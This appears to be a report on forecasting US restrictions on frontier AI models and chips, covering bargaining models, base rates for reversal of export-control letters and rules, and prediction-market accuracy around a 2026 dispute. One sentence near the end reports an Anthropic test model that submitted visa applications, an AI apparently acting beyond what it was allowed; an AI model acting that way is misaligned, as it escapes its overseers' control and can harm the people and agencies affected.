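Presidential decisions cause the largest forecasting errors. If Trump decides a matter himself, the outcome is his position, but adding him to the table as a fifth player with a high capability would move the forecast only part of the way towards it. It is better to make two forecasts and attach a probability to each. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the President decides and wants 10, and a 60 per cent chance that the agencies settle on 46. The average is about 32, an outcome that neither case produces. A forecaster who looked only at the average would put the chance of a control stricter than 30 at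 about even, when it is closer to 60 per cent. Most of the abrupt changes in chip policy came from the President, so the probability of an override deserves as much work as all the other scores.

Players also hide or exaggerate what they want. The formula rewards exaggeration because, as Golub notes, it has no penalty for extreme positions. If the security agencies in the example asked for 100 while privately wanting 80, a forecaster who believed them would raise the predicted compromise from 46 to 52. The median would stay at 50, so it is worth calculating both. Positions that anonymous officials leak to reporters need the same caution.

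Many disputes involve more than one dimension. The 2026 dispute over AI testing, for example, was about both how much oversight models should have and who should provide it. In the European data, a single dimension explained only about a third of the variation in positions. Players with two issues to settle can trade, as the departments did over satellites in March 1996, and scoring each issue separately would miss the trade. But trades have limits because they affect third parties. Schneider and colleagues report that the trades predicted by one European model would have done third parties about twice as much harm as good, which may be why adding trades did not improve the forecasts.

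Sometimes the only choices are the two ends of the scale. If they were no control (0) or a licence for all foreign access (100), a forecast of 46 would match neither, and the forecaster should compare the weights behind them. The aides and the Treasury group, with a combined weight of 1.01, are nearer to 0. The security agencies, with 0.63, are nearer to 100, and Commerce is exactly halfway. The option of no control would win if Commerce stayed out, but the licence requirement would win by 1.11 to 1.01 if Commerce joined the security agencies.

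The most serious weakness in the evidence is hindsight. As Slapin describes the European interviews, the same informants supplied both the players' positions and the outcome. An expert who knows that a government got its way may remember it as more determined or more powerful than it seemed at the time, which would make any formula based on those scores look more accurate than it is. A language model that scores agencies from old speeches would have the same problem if its training data included news of how the dispute ended. To avoid this, several people can independently record dated scores before the decision, or a language model can be tested only on disputes that ended after its training cutoff.

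Schneider and colleagues point out that the European sample also leaves out proposals that the Commission withdrew or that the governments had not settled in time. A formula that does well on such data predicts what a decision will say, assuming there is one. A sample chosen this way would have left out Commerce's 2026 draft on worldwide chip licensing, which the department withdrew.

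## Predicting when a control comes and how long it lasts

The bargaining formulas estimate the content of a decision, if there is one. A company that builds on a frontier model also needs to know when a restriction might come and how long it would last. A count of how earlier controls began and ended is a better starting point for those questions than the agencies' positions.

### Nine cases

| Control | Route | Start | End | Length |
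|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 days |
| Chip-design software for China | Letters | May 2025 | July 2025 | About 40 days |
| H20 chip | Letter | April 2025 | July 2025 | About 3 months |
| A100 and H100 chips | Letters, then a rule | August 2022 | None by December 2026 | 51 months so far |
| Affiliates of blacklisted companies | Rule | September 2025 | Suspended November 2025 | About 6 weeks |
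| AI Diffusion Rule | Rule | 13 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 4 months |
| Encryption on Commerce's 1996 terms | Executive order and rule | 30 December 1996 | 14 January 2000 | 3 years |
| All commercial satellites at Commerce | Executive order and rule | November 1996 | 15 March 1999 | 2 years 4 months |
| All commercial satellites at State | Statute | 15 March 1999 | November 2014 | 15 years 8 months |

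Several of these lengths depend on which start or end date one uses. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) dates the end of the Anthropic letter to 30 June, but *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would begin restoring access the next day. Commerce had jurisdiction over all commercial satellites for three years counting from Clinton's decision in March 1996, or 28 months counting from when the transfer took effect. The H20 ban ended when the government agreed to grant licences, although sellers still needed them.

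The Diffusion Rule's duration is the hardest to define. It lasted four months from publication to BIS's announcement that it was rescinding the rule, 22 months until BIS removed the text, and zero months if one counts only the time most companies had to comply.

Among the controls that ended, letters lasted weeks or months, rules lasted from weeks to years, and the one statute lasted longest. This roughly matches how hard each is to undo. The control that began with the 2022 letters on the A100 and H100 is an exception, because Commerce replaced the letters with a public rule within six weeks. BIS has considered sales of chips of that class case by case since January 2026, but sellers still need a licence, so the control has not ended.

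### The reversal rate

A reversal rate is the number of reversals divided by the total time at risk, which is the time that controls were in force and somebody could have reversed them. A control that is still in force adds to the time at risk but not to the number of reversals. Leaving such controls out would overstate the reversal rate, just as studying only divorces would understate how long marriages last.

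If the rate r stays constant, the chance of a reversal within t months is 1 − e^(−r × t). The Anthropic letter lasted 0.6 months and the H20 ban about 3, which gives 2 reversals in 3.6 months, or 0.56 a month. The chance of reversal within one month is then 43 per cent. The estimate changes a great deal as other letters come in:

| Letters counted | Reversals | Months at risk | Chance of reversal within a month |
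|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and H20 | 2 | 3.6 | 43% |
| Plus chip-design software | 3 | 4.9 | 46% |
| Plus the 2022 letters, until the October rule replaced them | 3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Plus the 2022 letters, until December 2026 | 3 | 55.9 | 5% |

The last two rows use the same letters and differ only in whether they count a letter that becomes a rule as the same control. It is the same control for a company that wants to sell the chip. The six-week version is better for someone asking whether Commerce will withdraw a letter without replacing it.

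The 5 per cent figure is also misleading for new letters, because it spreads the reversals evenly over four years when all of them came early. There were 3 reversals in the 7.9 months at risk that fell within three months of a letter, and none in the 48 months at risk after that. On these figures, a new letter has about a two-in-three chance of ending within three months. Letters that last longer may tend to turn into something more permanent, but this has happened only once.

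The same calculation works for published rules. The encryption, Diffusion and affiliates rules ended or were suspended, while the October 2022 chip rule remains in force. That is 3 reversals in about 92 months across the four rules, or a 32 per cent chance of reversal within a year. The statute gives 1 reversal in nearly 16 years, or about 6 per cent a year, but that rate comes from the satellite case alone.

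These estimates are unreliable for two reasons. First, they rest on very few cases. Two reversals in 3.6 months are statistically compatible with a true monthly chance of reversal anywhere from about 7 to 87 per cent. Second, the sample includes only controls that became news. Commerce sends letters privately, and Just Security found that these letters have often preceded broader restrictions, so the missing cases are probably letters that lasted. Adding five letters that each lasted more than three months would lower the estimated chance of an early reversal from two in three to one in three.

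All three reversed letters date from Trump's second term, and the letters that lasted date from Biden's, so the data can't separate the effect of the route from the effect of the President. A forecast for 2027 should give more weight to the Trump letters, since he will still be in office, but they have the shortest record.

The rate would not have done well in June 2026 either. On 12 June a forecaster could have counted only the H20 and software letters. Those 2 reversals in 4.3 months give a 24 per cent chance that Commerce would lift the Anthropic letter by 30 June, which it did. On 16 June traders on a prediction market put the chance at about even. They could use facts about the case, such as David Sacks's public hope that Fable would soon be back on sale. A forecast should start from the base rate, but case evidence of that quality is a good reason to move away from it.

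### Splitting the question

"Will a frontier model be under a binding federal restriction that lasts?" is hard to answer in one go. It is easier to ask whether an office with the authority will act, by which route, and whether the restriction will survive 90 days. The answers multiply, provided that each one assumes the answers before it:

P(lasting control) = P(office acts) × sum over routes of [P(route, if it acts) × P(survives 90 days, by that route)]

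Commerce has issued one binding order against an American company's hosted model. Counting from when Trump took office, that is one order in 22.5 months, which implies a 9 per cent chance of another between 7 December 2026 and 12 February 2027, a period of 2.2 months. Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, it is one order in 8 months, which implies a 24 per cent chance. There is some reason to use the later start, because no earlier model had alarmed officials in the same way, but it falls just before the order being counted, which raises the rate.

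Ten per cent seems a fair starting estimate of the chance that officials impose a control, since they have lately got much of what they wanted by asking. The calculation assumes that they would act by letter 80 per cent of the time and by rule the other 20. It also assumes that half of letters survive 90 days, halfway between the estimates above, and that three-quarters of rules do, as in the four counted here. The chance that a control is imposed and survives 90 days is then 0.10 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.055, or between 5 and 6 per cent.

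The common mistake in the last step is to use a general survival rate. Most controls in force today are old and have lasted, but the question is about a new one, probably a letter. Splitting the question into steps also tends to make estimates too low, because each added step multiplies the estimate by a number less than one, and it is easy to forget another path to the same result. The steps here leave out an emergency order from the President.

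A forecast published in June suggests some caution about the whole method. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, assigned probabilities to four possible causes of the Anthropic dispute: political leverage (52 per cent), worry about foreign access (30), a sincere mistake (10) and a truly dangerous model (8). FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) gives a separate forecast for each cause. For example, the chance that Fable would return in a weakened form ranged from 14 per cent if the cause was a sincere mistake to 58 per cent if the model was dangerous. The average, weighted by the probability of each cause, is about 24 per cent.

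On 20 June this method gave 7 July as the median date for Fable's return to American customers. The same day, FutureSearch (2026) published a forecast of 2 July, made without splitting by cause. The model came back on 1 July. One case can't show that splitting is worse, but making both forecasts takes little work, and a large gap between them means that one contains a mistake.

Splitting didn't prevent the company's clear miss, either. The company thought foreign customers would probably not get Fable back in 2026, but they got it back on the same day as Americans. Officials had wanted the model withdrawn altogether, so once they were satisfied, they had no reason to keep the part of the order about foreigners. It was natural to expect foreigners' access to return last because the order named them.

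### Signs that a control is coming

Each route leaves different traces in public, and the amount of warning varies a good deal.

| Sign | Route it concerns | Warning it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Entry on the budget office's public list of rules under review | Rule | None in February 2026, when Commerce withdrew the draft after 15 days |
| News of a private letter | Rule | 5 weeks, September to October 2022 |
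| Leaked text of a draft | Executive order | About 2 weeks, May to June 2026 |
| Text in the House's annual defence bill | Statute | 5 months, May to October 1998 |
| Judges' questions at a hearing | End of a control | 4 months, May to September 2026 |

A leaked text is much more useful for prediction than a description of one, as the May draft of the order on AI testing showed. Judges' questions were also useful in the Pentagon case, where all three judges voted the way their remarks at the hearing had suggested.

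A letter comes with no such warning. In June the first sign was a private call the day before the order. Nobody outside could have forecast the day, so a company's best protection is to know how often such letters are sent and have a second model ready.

Vacancies are a sign that an agency will be slow to write rules. The short-staffed BIS took about a year to close the gap over Chinese subsidiaries. An empty rulemaking office should therefore make a new rule less likely and the accidental lapse of an old one more likely. It has little effect on letters, which need only one signature.

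Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die. This deadline applies to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, and to McCaul's bill on letters. Unless their text is in a defence bill that passes before then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and a new statute by mid-February would be close to impossible.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

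Three dates matter for any control: when officials announce it, when it becomes legally binding, and when they begin or stop enforcing it. These dates can be far apart, as they were for the Diffusion Rule, so people will disagree about the answer to a forecasting question that doesn't specify which date it covers.

The date a business cares about may be a fourth one, when customers lose or regain the product. On 30 June 2026, Commerce had lifted the order but Fable was still unavailable. The gap between a change in the order and a change in access could be longer next time. FutureSearch points out that Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only to vetted American organisations, so it could probably keep an American service running under a new ban on foreigners. The questions "Is the order in force?" and "Have Americans lost access?" might then have opposite answers for months.

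*Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, an unusually careful question on the play-money betting site Manifold, asks whether the government will restrict a model other than Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by the end of 2026. Only a new, binding restriction counts, not threats, drafts, chip controls or companies' own limits. An order counts once the government issues it, even if a court or an official later cancels it. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 does not count because it followed a government request rather than a binding restriction. The remaining weakness is that a letter imposing a restriction can stay secret, so the question could resolve no when the true answer is yes.

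Detailed rules for judging a forecast do not help if outsiders cannot check the facts. FutureSearch estimated a 40 per cent chance that American access would return without Anthropic having to meet the White House's broader demands, which included nearly unbreakable safeguards and a full account of who had used Mythos. Fable returned after Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Whether the filter met the demand for safeguards is a matter of opinion, and no public record lists what else Anthropic agreed to.

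### How the forecasters scored

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a yes-or-no forecast. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25.

Forecasters can expect the best score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 90 per cent to sound decisive, they can expect 0.25.

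The Anthropic letter attracted several markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, so that the price works as a probability. These are snapshots of their forecasts:

| Date in June 2026 | Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Fable back before 1 July | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 16 | Government lifts the ban by 30 June | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
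| Middle of the month | Public access by 31 July | 78% | Yes | 0.05 |
| 24 | Fable back for Americans by 30 June | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| 24 | Fable back for Americans by 1 July | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| 30 | Fable back for Americans by 3 July | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |

Octagon AI recorded the prices of 14 June, when traders also gave a 79 per cent chance that Fable would return before 20 June. The traders seem to have thought the order was a misunderstanding, as Anthropic had said. The 16 June price comes from CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026), which counted 93 traders and warned that a waiver or partial relief might not count as lifting the ban. The forecast for the end of July comes from Manifold's *Will the public officially be able to access Fable 5 again*.

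Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* copied the 24 June prices from Polymarket, the largest of these markets. The prices for 30 June and 1 July differed by 24 points, although the dates are only a day apart. That gap turned out to be right, but perhaps by luck, because the 30 June contract had seen only $40 of trading in total.

The 24 per cent price deserves little weight for the same kind of reason. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* reports a price of 99 per cent on 1 July, up 75 points in a day, but all of the contract's trading took place within that same day, so the 30 June price was an opening guess.

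These six scores average 0.30, slightly worse than always saying 50 per cent. This is weak evidence against the markets, because the six questions concern one event and so amount to little more than one test. A market's price also depends on who may trade. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section headed "Prohibition on participation in prediction markets". If it keeps intelligence staff out, prices on decisions like this one would reflect less inside knowledge, and outsiders would have less reason to defer to those prices.

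Manifold's question about a second model is a separate test and is still open. In mid-June, traders put the chance at 52 per cent. One automated trader put it near 70, reasoning that the government had shown its willingness by acting once and had 195 days left to act again. No second binding order had become public by early December. If none does by the end of the year, those forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.27 and 0.49.

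Research on political forecasting mostly supports using simple rules and base rates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that 284 experts struggled to forecast better than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue. He later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, reported that less than an hour of training, which included the use of base rates, improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each year of the tournament.

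*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters in the same tournament. Markets beat a plain average of people's forecasts but lost to an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. This is a reason to poll several informed people and track their accuracy, particularly on questions where a market has very little money in it. However, the tournament questions were mostly about public events abroad, and nobody has shown that the same gains carry over to decisions that a few officials make quickly.

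### A template for 12 February 2027

The White House's Super Intelligence Force must make its recommendations by 12 February 2027. It can only advise, so a forecaster has to predict its recommendations separately from any order another office issues in the meantime.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

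The suspension of the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies runs out in January unless BIS extends it again. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* also requires a Pentagon committee on advanced AI to report by 31 January. The committee's subjects include how people can override AI systems and how adversaries might use them, so its report may give the Defense Department a written position two weeks before the force finishes.

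The forecasts below are judgements, meant as starting points. One column gives the forecast if rival agencies shape the result, and the other gives the forecast if a single planner does. The combined forecast gives the first a third of the weight, because agency conflict explained roughly a third of the ten chip decisions.

| Question | Agency conflict | One planner | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
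| 1. Will the White House or the force announce by 12 February that the President has the recommendations? | 45% | 70% | 62% |
| 2. Will the government publish them by 31 March? | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| 3. If published, do they call for any binding duty on developers? | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| 4. If published, do they put all model testing in one office? | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| 5. Will any federal office issue a new binding restriction on a named model by 12 February? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
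| 6. If so, will it still bind the company 90 days later? | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Question 1 needs an exact time because small delays are likely. In August, the White House announced the voluntary testing scheme two days late, and a similar delay in February would run into the public holiday on Monday the 15th. The estimate for Question 2 is lower than for Question 1 because the text of the August scheme was still unpublished in September.

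Question 3 covers any duty with a legal penalty, whether the force wants Congress or an agency to create it, and excludes pledges. There are good reasons for a low number. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, led to a warning to companies but no order (Stan describes both). Emil Michael, who is wary of slowing developers, is building the system through which companies will report incidents. If that system shows that companies have hidden a serious incident, the number should rise sharply.

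The two columns differ most on Questions 1 and 4, so those questions test the theory best. If the force recommends dividing the testing among agencies, the conflict forecast on Question 4 will score 0.01 and the planner's 0.09. If it recommends one office, they will score 0.81 and 0.49. An analyst who thinks either column is wrong should change it now and record the date, because a forecast revised after the announcement can't be scored.

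Question 5 should use Manifold's rules, with an added line that a letter disclosed later counts from the day the company received it. The answers to Questions 5 and 6 together give the 5 to 6 per cent chance of a lasting restriction calculated above. A new model release, or reports that an official has asked a company to withdraw a model, should raise the answer to Question 5 the same day. If the company agrees to the request, the answer should fall again, because officials will no longer need an order.
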